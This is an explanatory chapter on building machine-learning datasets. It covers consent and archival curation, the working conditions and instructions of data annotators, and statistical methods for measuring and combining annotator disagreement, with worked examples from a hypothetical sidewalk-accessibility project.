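Orr and Crawford (2024), in *Building Better Datasets*, drew seven recommendations from what the 18 creators told them:

1. Diversify the data and audit them before release. The IKEA team filmed people assembling different pieces of furniture in the same room, so that a model could not guess the activity from the background.
2. Aim for quality, which includes looking at the data. A creator of WorldStrat, a collection of satellite images, found black bars across some of the pictures by inspecting them.
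3. Start early and expect to start again. One creator put the chance that a first version would be the final one at "almost zero".
4. Document the dataset openly, including its faults. This can be risky, since another creator believed that reviewers copy the limitations authors admit to and use them as reasons for rejection.
5. Design for particular users and try to prevent harmful uses. Another of WorldStrat's creators had previously assembled satellite images of refugee camps and destroyed villages in Darfur. That team never released them, because an armed group might have used them to find targets.
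6. Treat privacy and consent as more than legal requirements. Scrapers should identify themselves, obey websites that ask them to stay away and avoid overloading servers. Some creators also delete data on request, but this leaves people to discover for themselves that they are in a dataset.
7. Make the dataset you need instead of adapting whatever is online.

This advice comes from experience, and the study did not test whether teams that follow it build better datasets. Several recommendations also require time and money that the same people said they lacked. The IKEA team knew it had too few women and released its dataset anyway.

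### Borrowing from archives

Individual creators might do better with an institution behind them. Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, suggest learning from archivists, who have long had to decide whose records to keep. The Hoover Archives in California starts with a mission statement that sets out the subjects it exists to document. A committee turns this into a policy on what to collect and where to look. Professional staff then judge whether each set of papers fits the mission, is authentic and rare, and will be useful to future generations. Finally, they go through the individual papers and may discard some that are private or irrelevant. Archivists record these decisions so that people can later find out what they rejected as well as what they kept.

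Other practices deal with consent and power. In a community archive, the group that the material represents owns the collection. Mukurtu, a platform built for Indigenous communities, lets people describe their material in their own words, mark it as sensitive and decide who may see it. Small archives share costs by joining consortia. Professional associations can expel archivists who break their code of ethics, which gives archivists some protection against an employer who wants to lower standards.

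Jo and Gebru apply these ideas to WebText, the dataset that OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-2. OpenAI built WebText by collecting pages linked from Reddit posts that had at least three more upvotes than downvotes. This produced 8 million documents, but Reddit's American users were disproportionately young, male and urban. Jo and Gebru draft a mission statement for a companion dataset of English from Americans who seldom write online. Its makers would search community archives, record oral histories and send collection kits to rural areas.

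Scale is the obvious difficulty, as Jo and Gebru acknowledge. Spending a minute on each document in WebText would take one person about 67 years of full-time work, and later language models have used far more text. A committee could still decide which websites and archives to draw on, and record why. Appraising each document is more realistic for small specialised datasets, or for the test sets used to compare models.

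Archives can also be unfair. Until the 1960s, they mostly kept the records of governments and elites, and a curator with a narrow mission can exclude people just as a web scraper can. Critics have faulted consortia for bureaucracy and for giving richer members more power. Jo and Gebru reply that several layers of review at least involve more people in decisions than leaving a dataset to a single engineer. Their argument is reasonable, but they did not compare models trained on curated data with models trained on scraped data.

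### The price of consent

In November 2025, researchers at Sony AI published *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025), which describes in detail what it takes to build a dataset with consent. Their dataset, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), is for testing whether computer vision models work equally well for different people. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The researchers compared it with 27 datasets that others had used for similar tests. Most of the 27 had been scraped, seven had been withdrawn by their makers, and consent was mentioned for only four.

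Sony paid three vendors about $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each. It spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a platform for the data. Sony released just over a third of the images, so the total comes to about $74 per released image, not counting the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. GeoDE, a dataset without human subjects, cost $1.08 per image. At Sony's price of $10.75, 100 million images would cost more than $1 billion, so this method can supply a test set but not the training data for a large model. Part of the expense was fair pay, as the median participant received 12 times the local minimum wage. The team wrote in a post titled *FHIBE* that it had not expected established ethical practices to be so hard to apply.

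Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay, which Xiang and colleagues say is unusual when companies pay for data. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that Sony checks the participant's identity, removes their images within 30 days, publishes a new version of the dataset and emails everyone who downloaded the old one to tell them to delete it. Sony cannot undo research or software that others have already derived from the images.

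Consent was also hard to verify. The team discarded 5,855 images, a fifth of what the vendors delivered, because of problems with consent or copyright forms, and another 3,848 because the person who submitted them might not have been the person in the picture. Staff then searched the web for photographs of 400 of the remaining people and found photographs of 14. If the others were similar, a few dozen people in the released dataset may also have pictures online that someone else could have submitted. Some of them may have posted and submitted the pictures themselves, and the search would have missed photographs on private pages. Xiang and colleagues suspect that fair pay attracted fraud, especially because vendors paid more for pictures of people who were hard to recruit, such as older people.

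Sony collected FHIBE's images with consent, but the dataset still represents some groups poorly. Sony wanted roughly equal numbers of people across 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but got too many young people and too few older ones. Africa accounts for 44.7% of the images and Europe for 4.4%. Hutiri and Hoag report that participants had to pass an English test, and that residents of mainland China and four American states could not take part. The images are also more alike than scraped ones, as people tend to stand close to the camera in the middle of the frame. This probably helps explain why models often did better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets. A developer who tested a model only on FHIBE might therefore overestimate how well it will work elsewhere.

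### When inclusion means surveillance

Some people have good reason to want to stay out of a dataset, so their absence is not always a fault to correct. Jo and Gebru recall that in December 1941, after the attack on Pearl Harbor, *Life* magazine printed annotated photographs and claimed they showed readers how to tell Japanese faces from Chinese ones. Facial recognition can now single people out in a similar way. If it works poorly on a persecuted minority, adding more of their faces to the training data could make them easier to track. Orr and Crawford warn that in such cases collecting diverse data can become "predatory inclusion".

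One reply is that a system can still be used on people who were left out of its data. The makers of a face dataset that Scheuerman and colleagues examined argued that a group can be scarce in test data and still be a frequent target, in which case its members suffer the system's mistakes. People also want some systems to work for them. A program that looks for melanoma in photographs needs examples of all skin colours, because people whose skin colour is missing from the data may get a worse diagnosis.

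The melanoma case is a strong argument for inclusion because the people who provide the data can benefit from greater accuracy. In a surveillance system, greater accuracy reduces wrongful identifications but also makes the intended tracking more effective.

A team can sometimes also reduce errors without collecting more photographs of faces. Using the FHIBE dataset, Xiang and colleagues found that three models for checking whether two photographs show the same person were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her/hers". They traced this to greater variety in hairstyles, and suggested making models less sensitive to hair instead of gathering more pictures of groups that already face too much scrutiny. They did not retrain a model to test this. Sony's terms forbid using FHIBE to evaluate tools for law enforcement or emotion recognition, but Hutiri and Hoag say that the company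 will not track how people use the dataset after downloading it.

The sidewalk project has a smaller version of the same problem. If wheelchair users photograph their usual routes, the city will get better coverage of the streets that matter to them, but it will also have a record of where disabled people live and travel. The city could ask them to start a few blocks from home, and it could delete names and times after checking the pictures.

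## Who labels the data, and under whose instructions

Once the city has its photographs, somebody has to label each one "passable" or "blocked". Labelling 10,000 photographs is slow and dull, so the city will probably pay outsiders to do it. It could post the job on a crowdsourcing platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where strangers do short online tasks for small payments, or hire an annotation company with its own offices and managers. Either way, the city is the "requester", because it commissions the labels and writes the instructions. Annotation companies call requesters "clients".

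### Three jobs at two annotation companies

Researchers studying bad labels have mostly looked for the cause in the labellers. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) looked at who gives the labellers their instructions. They did several weeks of fieldwork in mid-2019 at two annotation companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They also interviewed managers of larger companies in Iraq, Kenya and India, and staff at a Berlin firm that uses labelled images, for 24 interviews in total.

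Both companies hire poor or vulnerable people and sell their work at low prices, which the industry calls impact sourcing. The Buenos Aires company employed about 200 data workers, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. It paid them $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum at the time, which left them far below the poverty line. The Sofia company paid about 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees from the Middle East, per picture. Most were satisfied with the pay but wanted steadier work.

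One of the jobs in Sofia was to label faces for a mobile phone product. The client's instructions, which fitted in an email, told annotators to draw a box around each face and choose a sex, an age band and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. The list had no separate entry for people from the Middle East, where nearly all the company's workers came from. Yet Ali, who managed the project, said nobody had asked a question about it. When the researcher doubted that anyone could tell from a photograph whether a person was over 65, Ali zoomed in on the skin around the eyes and said, "Everything is clear!" The company's founder, Eva, said they asked the client in doubtful cases and "usually obey everything that they say".

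A Spanish client controlled another job more tightly. It wanted annotators to outline the damage in photographs of cars, and it supplied step-by-step instructions and its own labelling software, with a fixed list of car parts. Ali checked the outlines every day and called annotators into the office when their work was inconsistent. He did not know what the labels were for, though Eva believed they were for an insurance app. Annotators who don't know how the labels will be used can't judge which mistakes matter.

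In Buenos Aires, a potential client asked several companies to count and classify the vehicles in the same video of a gas station as a trial job. This time the annotators could choose the categories. They started with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added others, and wondered whether an SUV was a car. The freedom made them uneasy, and they settled such questions by guessing what the client would want. The quality analyst found that the work went faster if each annotator counted only one category. But then nobody would check the counts, and the client would not pay for a second count.

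When annotators at this company have a question, it normally goes to a reviewer, then a team leader, then a quality analyst and finally the client. The client can change the categories, instructions, deadline and budget. Managers can choose the staff, explain the instructions differently and correct labels. Annotators can choose from the labels they are offered and ask questions. One reviewer, Elisabeth, was once certain of an interpretation until the client rejected it, and she concluded that "I had been wrong all along". At both companies, people defined quality as doing what the client expects, so a label that faithfully applies a bad category still counts as good.

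The researchers chose impact sourcing companies partly because these were the most willing to give them access, and partly because they expected conflicts over power to be easier to see there. The interviews were in English, which many of the Sofia annotators spoke only to a limited extent, so some of their confidence that the work was easy may reflect what they were able to say in English.

### Managing annotators by numbers

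*Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes daily work at two annotation centres in smaller Indian cities and towns, based on 160 hours of observation in mid-2022. Clients paid the centres either for a volume of work, such as 50,000 tasks a day, or for a number of full-time annotators.

One client sold a system that let shoppers leave a store without checking out. When the software could not identify what a shopper had taken, an annotator in India corrected the bill almost immediately. Every week the client specified how many annotators it needed on each shift. In a sample plan for 96 annotators, 12 could have Thursday off but only six could have Sunday, because stores in North America were busier at weekends. Annotators got six days off a month, with no guarantee that any would fall on a weekend.

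Managers also sent the client a daily report of tasks received, completed and left over, the number of annotators, and their hours. When the labelling software failed for three hours, the report included a one-line note about it under the table. Hourly targets and average handling times were also important.

Chandhiramowuli and colleagues object to what they call "total countability", the assumption that counting can manage everything, including quality. In the sidewalk project, an annotator who spends ten minutes deciding whether a ramp is too steep and one who guesses in five seconds each complete one task, so the daily report would make the guesser look better. The researchers don't want to abolish counting, and nobody could staff three shifts without it. But a client could ask for other numbers, such as how many questions the annotators raised and how many of these led to clearer instructions.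 The study shows how clients' numbers shape the work, but it did not measure whether they make the labels worse.

### Screening strangers on a platform

A crowdsourcing platform has no team leader, and requesters usually know almost nothing about the people who take their tasks. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 52 requesters in the United States, 38 doing research and 14 doing commercial work. Nearly all had used Mechanical Turk. Most had only a vague idea of who their workers were, but many worried about "bad actors" who answer at random to get paid.

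Requesters rely on proxies to keep them out, just as the employer used sales figures to identify good salespeople. One popular proxy is the percentage of a worker's past submissions that other requesters approved. One interviewee set the minimum at 98% and another at 99%. Requesters also disagreed about whether a worker should have completed 50, 100 or 1,000 tasks. Some accepted only workers in English-speaking countries, which excludes fluent speakers elsewhere.

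A worker's approval rating can fall because of a requester's mistake. Suppose a worhas completed 200 tasks and had 198 approved, for a rating of 99%. A requester with a faulty answer key then rejects another 20. The rating drops to 90% (198 of 220), and the worker needs 1,980 approvals in a row to get back to 99%. Until then, the worker may not qualify for the better tasks. Some requesters also reject good work on purpose, because they can keep the labels without paying.

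Requesters check submitted work for suspicious patterns, such as always choosing the first answer, and for wrong answers to trick questions. One requester's trick questions were so hard that workers called their author an "evil genius". Other requesters reject work submitted too quickly. But someone who draws boxes around objects all day is much faster than a requester who has drawn a few for practice, so a speed limit can exclude the most skilled workers.

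Requesters' estimates of time also affect pay. Of those who explained how they estimated time, 12 had made a rough guess, nine had timed colleagues and only three had run a formal trial with workers. The most common way to set pay was to multiply the estimated time by the local minimum wage, often about $12 an hour, while 11 requesters picked an amount that seemed right. At $12 an hour, a requester who guesses that a task takes two minutes will pay 40 cents, but if it takes four minutes, the worker earns $6 an hour.

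Rothschild and colleagues conclude that these proxies are inconsistent and often measure the wrong thing. The examples support this, but nobody compared the labels of people who passed a screen with those of people who failed it. One interviewee calculated that "Master" workers, for whom Amazon charges extra, were worth the money because their results were so much better. Another thought ordinary filters could find workers who were just as good. Requesters need some protection from bots and random answers, but a short, paid trial of the actual task would probably be fairer than a rating, as long as the person who marks it knows the subject.

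### Bias or power?

Requesters who distrust annotators often worry about their opinions as well as their honesty. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2022), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, argue that this worry directs attention to the wrong people. They open with a 2015 case in which Facebook's software classified the names of hundreds of Indigenous North American users as not real and cancelled their accounts. They agree that adding more Indigenous names to the training data, as a remedy for bias, is part of the answer, but it leaves out who decides what a real name is and whether Facebook needs to require real names at all.

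They find the same habit in research on labelling. Studies that try to remove annotators' biases tend to assume that each example has one true label, that annotators are free to follow their own judgement, and that doing so makes the data worse. The fieldwork in Buenos Aires and Sofia is good evidence that annotators lack this freedom, as is the situation of Melba, a retired Venezuelan who did data work to supplement a monthly pension worth one dollar. Someone who depends on a platform and can be banned for ignoring instructions is unlikely to tell a requester that the categories make no sense.

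If this argument is right, better pay and more say for annotators should improve the labels, and they probably would correct some faults. Several annotators in Sofia complained of tight deadlines, and people with more time make fewer careless mistakes. A higher fee per picture might not help, though, because it would still reward speed. A larger budget would have paid for the second count at the gas station. Annotators who could report problems without risking their income would be more likely to tell the city that its two buttons leave no way to record "passable with help".

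The seven ethnicity categories are a harder case, because the annotators had no objection to them. Miceli and colleagues would expect this, since in their view people who always work under other people's categories come to see them as natural. That may be true, but if both complaints and contentment are signs of power, it is hard to see what would count against the theory. Someone could test it by showing annotators several competing lists, without telling them which was the client's, and asking which made sense.

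Other faults would remain even if the city treated its annotators well. A well-paid annotator can't see a curb behind a parked car or read a person's ethnicity from a face. An annotator who has never used a wheelchair may not know what height of curb would stop one. Annotators' own opinions also matter, at least when the task is to judge opinions, as one of the studies the commentary criticises argued. Annotators had nothing to do with the hospital software that used cost as a measure of illness.

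Most of these remaining faults come from requesters' decisions, so Miceli and colleagues are right to examine those decisions. They are less convincing if readers take them to mean that better working conditions will fix the data, because their article is a commentary, and neither it nor the earlier fieldwork compares labels produced under different conditions. People who live below the poverty line should earn more whether or not higher pay improves their labels.

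### Labels from people who know the neighbourhood

A requester can make up for missing knowledge by hiring people who have it. A group of social workers and computer scientists did this in Chicago for software meant to detect signs of aggression and grief in the tweets of young people with ties to gangs. *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compares two pairs of annotators who labelled the same 1,851 tweets, all with images, for aggression, loss and substance use.

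A local violence prevention organisation helped the team hire one pair as "domain experts". They were a Black man in his early twenties from the community and a Black woman in her late twenties who did outreach for the organisation. The team taught them to use the software but did not define the three labels for them, because it wanted to learn the definitions from them.

The other pair were social work students, one Black and one White, with experience of youth work. They trained for much longer than most annotators do. They learned about local history and gang rivalries, spent a week observing 20 of the Twitter users, and labelled 100 practice tweets, which a trainer reviewed.

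The students' labels still differed from the domain experts'. When the researchers asked the experts to explain a sample of the disagreements, the experts pointed to things the students had no way of recognising. One picture showed a handmade card of a type that people make in prison, so the tweet was about loss. Some drawings of faces were portraits of local rappers who had been killed. The experts could also tell a hand sign that shows gang membership from one that insults the gang.

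The table shows the correlation between different annotators' labels. A value of 1 means the labels match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Annotators compared | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two students | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| The two domain experts | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Students and domain experts, with each pair's labels merged | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

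The students and experts mostly agreed on loss and substance use, so trained students may be good enough for those labels. The students agreed with each other about loss more than the experts did, but that doesn't show they were right, because the agreement could have come from their shared training. On aggression, the students barely agreed even with each other, and that label could also do the most harm if police or schools got hold of it.

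With only two people in each group, the comparison can't separate local knowledge from individual habits. The groups also had different instructions, so some of the disagreement may be about what "aggression" means. The researchers interviewed only the domain experts about the disagreements, and these experts admitted they had sometimes clicked the wrong label by accident. On average, they finished the whole set within 48 hours of receiving it. The card and portrait examples are more persuasive than the statistics because the explanations are specific and no general training would have supplied them.

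### Workshops on news about feminicide

The Chicago team chose the three labels before it hired anyone. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that let annotators change the categories too. The project concerned news reports of feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. Such reports often blame the victim or excuse the killer, and the researchers wanted a dataset of good and bad reporting that might help journalists and activists. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries took part, most of them activists, journalists or researchers.

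The researchers drafted a list of practices from existing guidelines. Good practices included using active verbs for what the killer did and giving a helpline number. Bad ones included sensational language and irrelevant details about the victim. The researchers then held an online workshop for 50 people in English, Spanish and Portuguese. In groups of five to ten, participants labelled up to three articles each and discussed the results. They suggested new categories, and the researchers extended the labelling to include photographs.

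A single list for everyone did not work. The English example "passionate outburst" became *crimen pasional* in Spanish, a phrase long used to excuse such murders. Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of the crime. The researchers therefore held separate two-hour workshops, in Spanish for about 30 people and in English for 14, and divided participants into groups of three to five by country or region.

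The aim was "tactical consensus", a practical agreement that a group negotiates so that it can build something for a particular context. Members don't have to agree about everything or pretend that the categories are universal. The Spanish-speaking groups, mostly from Latin America, managed this. For example, one group discussed how a report of "machete blows" carries a stigma in the Caribbean that a report of a shooting may not. They revised the category for reports that portray people as outsiders to cover details that mark someone's social class.

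The English-speaking participants came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and found it much harder to agree. A participant from Egypt pointed out that English-language reports there are usually more progressive than Arabic ones, so a dataset in English would misrepresent the country's news. For this task, living in the same region mattered more than sharing a language, which Gao and colleagues had hoped would indicate a common culture. They acknowledge that their participants already shared feminist commitments. Victims' families and tabloid editors, for instance, might not have reached any consensus.

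Afterwards, 28 people continued labelling articles on their own, with a group chat and a weekly video call for questions and support. They each labelled between one and 60 articles, with an average of 15.5.

The researchers did not want to rely on volunteers, because that would exclude people who could not afford to work unpaid, but they also did not want to run a piecework operation like the ones they were criticising. The first workshop was unpaid. At later ones, participants received $60 and group leaders $100. Everyone who labelled articles on their own received $40, and those who labelled five or more received another $50 to $150. Someone who labelled 60 articles therefore earned at most $190, or about $3 an article, compared with $40 for someone who labelled only one.

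The researchers did not announce these amounts at the start. They considered asking participants how payment should work, but decided that this would burden people with a question when the budget and the university's rules left them little influence over the answer. The researchers therefore set the pay themselves, even though the project was about sharing power. Some payments arrived late, and researchers sometimes had to advance the money. Most feedback was positive, although Gao and colleagues recognise that unhappy participants may have kept quiet.

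This method could not replace an annotation company. The 28 people labelled about 430 articles in total, counting repeats when more than one person labelled the same article, while some projects at the Indian centres produced more than 50,000 annotations a day. Dividing the workshops by language doubled the organisers' work, and they were still discussing whether they could manage a second workshop in Portuguese. The organisers did not compare the workshop labels with labels from an ordinary process, so the improvement in quality is plausible but unmeasured.

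A project could use workshops for the parts that need the most judgement. The city could ask a dozen wheelchair users to decide what "blocked" means, test the instructions and label a few hundred photographs for the test set. It could then pay other people to label the rest. The wheelchair users should also be able to say that the software is a bad idea. One participant in the feminicide project hoped that people would learn so much from producing the data that the AI system "may ultimately be unnecessary".

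### What a requester can do

Most projects will still hire strangers to label data, and requesters have a lot of control over how they treat these workers. *Ethics of Data Work*, by Yang, Strippel and colleagues (2025), published by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, sets out principles for academics who hire data workers. They developed the principles from two focus groups and two workshops that included data workers. Most of the principles would also suit a company or a city. Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves labels.

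The principles call for a living wage, or pay that meets the standards of the requester's own country if the workers' country has no living wage. This is a higher standard than the code of ethics of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, which requires the minimum wage of the region where people do the work. The company in Buenos Aires would have met the NeurIPS standard. The principles also say that requesters should include time for reading the instructions and coping with a slow connection when they estimate how long a task takes, and should cover platform and currency fees.

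Suppose a paid trial for the sidewalk project shows that labeling a photograph takes 30 seconds, and the city wants three people to label each one. The work would take 250 hours and cost $3,750 at $15 an hour, plus fees and the time for instructions. Halving the wage would save the city only $1,875.

Yang and colleagues ask requesters to be careful about rejecting work or blocking people, because both can damage a worker's record. They also suggest partial payment for people who complete most of a task successfully. The city can apply this advice by paying for doubtful labels even if it leaves them out of the dataset, and rejecting only obvious fraud. If 5% of the labels were useless, paying for them would cost less than $200.

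Before annotators start, the city should have somebody outside the team try to follow the instructions. It should tell annotators that wheelchair users will rely on the labels, and give them the name of a person who will answer questions, especially in the first few days. It should also pay them for pointing out mistakes in the task, and credit them when it publishes the dataset. This will give the city a record of what confused annotators, though it won't settle how to handle their disagreements about labels.

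News about murdered women is more likely to upset the people who label it than photographs of sidewalks are. When material could be upsetting, the requester should warn workers before they accept the task, pay them extra, allow breaks and longer deadlines, and provide psychological support. The requester keeps these duties even when using a platform or an annotation company, and should not run the project if they can't ensure the workers' well-being.

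## Combining labels when annotators disagree

Suppose the city gets three labels for each photograph, but the dataset has room for only one. For one photograph, two annotators choose "passable" and one chooses "blocked". The usual practice is to take the majority answer. That works if the third annotator clicked the wrong button. But if the third annotator was the only one who noticed a step behind a trash can, or the only one who has used a wheelchair, taking the majority answer discards the most useful label.

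### Why annotators disagree

Annotators may disagree because someone was careless, the instructions were unclear, the example is ambiguous, or people with different experience judge it differently. Each cause tends to produce a different pattern in the labels.

| Cause | Typical pattern | How to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | One person disagrees with everyone, even on easy examples | Give that person some of the same examples again | Replace the labels |
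| Unclear instructions | Annotators split over the same kind of case each time | Ask what rule they applied, then rewrite the instructions and relabel a sample | Keep the better instructions |
| Ambiguous example | People from every group split over the same example | Look for missing context | Add the context, or record the uncertainty |
| Differing standpoints | Members of a group agree with each other but not with another group | Compare agreement within and between groups once the instructions are clear | Decide whose judgement should count |

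These patterns are only a starting point, since a misunderstanding can look like carelessness. For *Auto-Features* (2026), annotators matched phrases in car adverts to a list of features. Two of the 44 annotator accounts agreed very little with a language model's labels. The researchers read the labels from these two accounts and found that both had misread the task and were linking phrases to bundles of unrelated features. "Alarm", for example, was linked to a power socket and a steering wheel.

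The effect of unclear instructions is easier to see, because a team can change the instructions. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues asked people whether comments on the TikTok accounts of German political parties were hostile to immigrants. In a pilot with a single question, agreement was 0.175 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers then asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49. They used a slightly different measure of agreement the second time, but that is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

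Most of the remaining disagreement was about the second question, and some of it arose because the comments were ambiguous. One comment said that "we" take people as they are and not as they should be, then added an emoji that signalled sarcasm and the word *Leitkultur*, a political term for the culture that immigrants are expected to adopt. The writer could have been mocking either tolerance or the demand to assimilate. The annotators also saw only the text of each comment, not the video it responded to.

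Annotators' standpoints can matter just as much. *Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods* cites research in which conservative annotators rated anti-Black speech as less toxic than others did, and African American English as more toxic. It also describes a project on replies to hateful posts, in which the team replaced crowdworkers with four psychologists because the crowdworkers' agreement scores were 0.2 or lower. Replacing them may have been sensible, but the low scores did not show that they were careless.

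Annotators can also disagree more than their labels show, because those who risk losing pay for dissenting have reason to give the answer they think is expected.

### What an agreement coefficient measures

The figures above are agreement coefficients. The simplest is Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two annotators agree with how often they would agree if each gave out the same labels in the same proportions but at random:

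κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two annotators label 100 photographs, and each calls 90 "passable" and 10 "blocked". They agree on 88 photographs, 84 passable and 4 blocked. By chance they would both say "passable" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "blocked" 1% of the time, so the expected agreement is 0.82:

κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

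The low kappa reflects a real problem despite the 88% agreement. Of the 16 photographs that at least one annotator called blocked, the two annotators agreed on only 4. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, also works when some labels are missing.

Agreement coefficients depend on how common each label is. If both annotators had labelled half the photographs blocked, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76. A fixed cut-off for "good" agreement is therefore risky, especially when the label that matters is rare.

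Researchers cannot tell from a low coefficient alone which of the four causes produced it. A high coefficient does not mean the labels are correct, because annotators can agree on a wrong label. *JABER* (2026), a study of quality control, points out that annotators who share an interface, or language models with similar training, can make the same mistake. For example, if a parked car hides the curb, three annotators may all wrongly label the sidewalk as passable.

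### Ten annotators and one comment

When annotators disagree because of their standpoints, the method of combining labels can determine the final label. In an invented example, ten people judge whether a comment is abusive. It comes from an online community whose members use an old insult as a friendly greeting. Six of the seven outsiders say the comment is abusive, and all three members say it is not.

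| Method | Score for "abusive" | Who gets how much say |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 60% | Every annotator counts equally |
| Average of the two group rates | 43% | Both groups count equally, whatever their size |
| Dawid–Skene model | 99.7% | People with higher estimated accuracy count for more |
| Community members only | 0% | Outsiders do not count |

**Majority vote** gives the most influence to the group with the most annotators, though it looks neutral. If the project had hired three outsiders and seven insiders, and each group's rate of "abusive" votes had stayed the same, the score would have been 26% and the label "not abusive".

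**Averaging the group rates** removes the effect of hiring. The outsiders' rate is 86% and the insiders' is 0%, so the average is 43%. Somebody still has to choose which groups to compare and justify giving them equal weight. The result also depends heavily on a few people. If one of the three insiders had called the comment abusive, the average would have risen to 60%.

**The Dawid–Skene model**, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, starts from the assumption that each example has one true label and that annotators report it with errors. It gives the probability that the true label is *k*, given everyone's votes:

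P(k | votes) = [π(k) × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(vⱼ | k)] / Σₘ [π(m) × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(vⱼ | m)]

Here π(k) is the prior, the proportion of examples whose true label is *k*. The term θⱼ(vⱼ | k) is the probability that annotator *j* would give the label they gave if the true label were *k*. The sign ∏ means multiplying these probabilities across annotators, and Σ means adding the results for every possible label.

Suppose that abusive and harmless comments are equally common, and that outsiders are right 80% of the time and insiders 60%. The two products are:

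If the comment is abusive: 0.8⁶ × 0.2 × 0.4³ = 0.003355

If it is not: 0.2⁶ × 0.8 × 0.6³ = 0.000011

The votes are about 303 times as likely if the comment is abusive as if it is not, which gives a probability of 99.7%. If there is one right answer and the accuracies are correct, that answer is almost certainly "abusive". This does not mean that nearly everyone finds the comment abusive. If the accuracies were the other way round, the same votes would give a probability of 11%.

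The result therefore depends on the estimated accuracies, and the usual way of estimating them favours the larger group. The software starts with rough labels, often from a majority vote, and scores each annotator by how well they match those labels. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to annotators with high scores, and repeats both steps until the results stabilise. Suppose seven outsiders mostly agree among themselves, and three insiders vote against them on 40% of comments. The majority will side with the outsiders, so the insiders will start with an estimated accuracy of about 60%, even if they understood every comment.

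Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that annotators make their errors independently. If the outsiders all misread the greeting for the same reason, their votes are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. Counting them as a single vote for "abusive" would lower the probability from 99.7% to 54%. Dawid–Skene is much safer when errors are independent and the correct answer doesn't depend on the annotators, as when people count the cars in a photograph.

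A project can also avoid choosing one label. It can store a **label distribution**, in this case 60% "abusive" and 40% "not abusive", and train a model to reproduce it. If the model's output is *q*, training tries to minimise

−[0.6 ln(q) + 0.4 ln(1 − q)]

which is smallest when *q* is 0.6. The model thus learns that people disagree about such comments. But the 60% still depends on whom the project hired, and a moderator who sees it still has to delete the comment or leave it up.

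**Models of individual annotators** keep more of the information. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) describes Jury Learning, in which a model predicts how different people would label a new comment. The user then chooses a "jury", for example half outsiders and half insiders, and sees its verdict. In one test, changing the jury altered 14% of decisions about toxic comments. Others can then see whose judgement counts and argue with that choice. But the model needs many labels from each group, and with only three insiders, its predictions of a community's view could easily reflect one person's habits.

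The right weighting depends on what the label is for, so no formula can settle it. Insiders understand the greeting better, so their labels should count for more when the platform wants to know whether members are insulting each other. Their approval should count for much less when the comment attacks people outside the community.

### How agreement thresholds changed ImageNet

The rule for combining labels can change a dataset even when nobody disputes the labels. The clearest example is the reconstruction of ImageNet mentioned earlier, described in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). The researchers showed Mechanical Turk workers grids of 48 photographs and asked them to select those containing a particular kind of object. At least ten workers saw each photograph, and the researchers recorded the proportion who selected it, which they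 called its selection frequency.

They then built three test sets from the same pool of photographs, with ten photographs for each kind of object. They checked all three by hand and removed photographs with incorrect labels. The table shows the average change in existing models' accuracy from the original test set.

| Photographs chosen | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
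| To match the selection frequencies in the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| From those that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Those that the most workers selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

The top and bottom rows differ by about 14 points, which is as large as the gap between the best and worst neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet from 2012 and a few models designed to match it. The photographs all came from one pool, so the selection rule is by far the most likely cause.

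The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one Paullada and colleagues draw from it, that so-called ground truth labels do not correspond to truth. As far as the researchers could tell, the labels in all three sets were correct, but requiring stricter agreement left photographs that were easier for the models. The ranking of the models hardly changed between the original test set and the reconstruction, so someone could still use the benchmark to choose between two models, but not to estimate how often a model would be wrong.

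The same thing could happen to the sidewalk project's 93% accuracy. Suppose annotators disagreed about 300 of the 2,000 test photographs, and the model matched the chosen label on 180 of those 300 and on 1,680 of the other 1,700. If the city tested the model only on the unanimous photographs, accuracy would rise to 99%, although the model would be no better at judging difficult curbs.

### The consensus trap, and when to insist on one answer

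Munir and colleagues argue in their review that machine learning routinely mistakes social disagreement for error. They closely read 346 papers, selected from 30,897 records from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. They object to treating annotators as "noisy sensors" whose readings need cleaning, because this removes the views of minorities along with the mistakes. They also criticise accuracy scores that assume one right answer. In the invented case, a model that outputs "abusive" is scored as fully correct against the majority label, although four of the ten annotators disagree with it.

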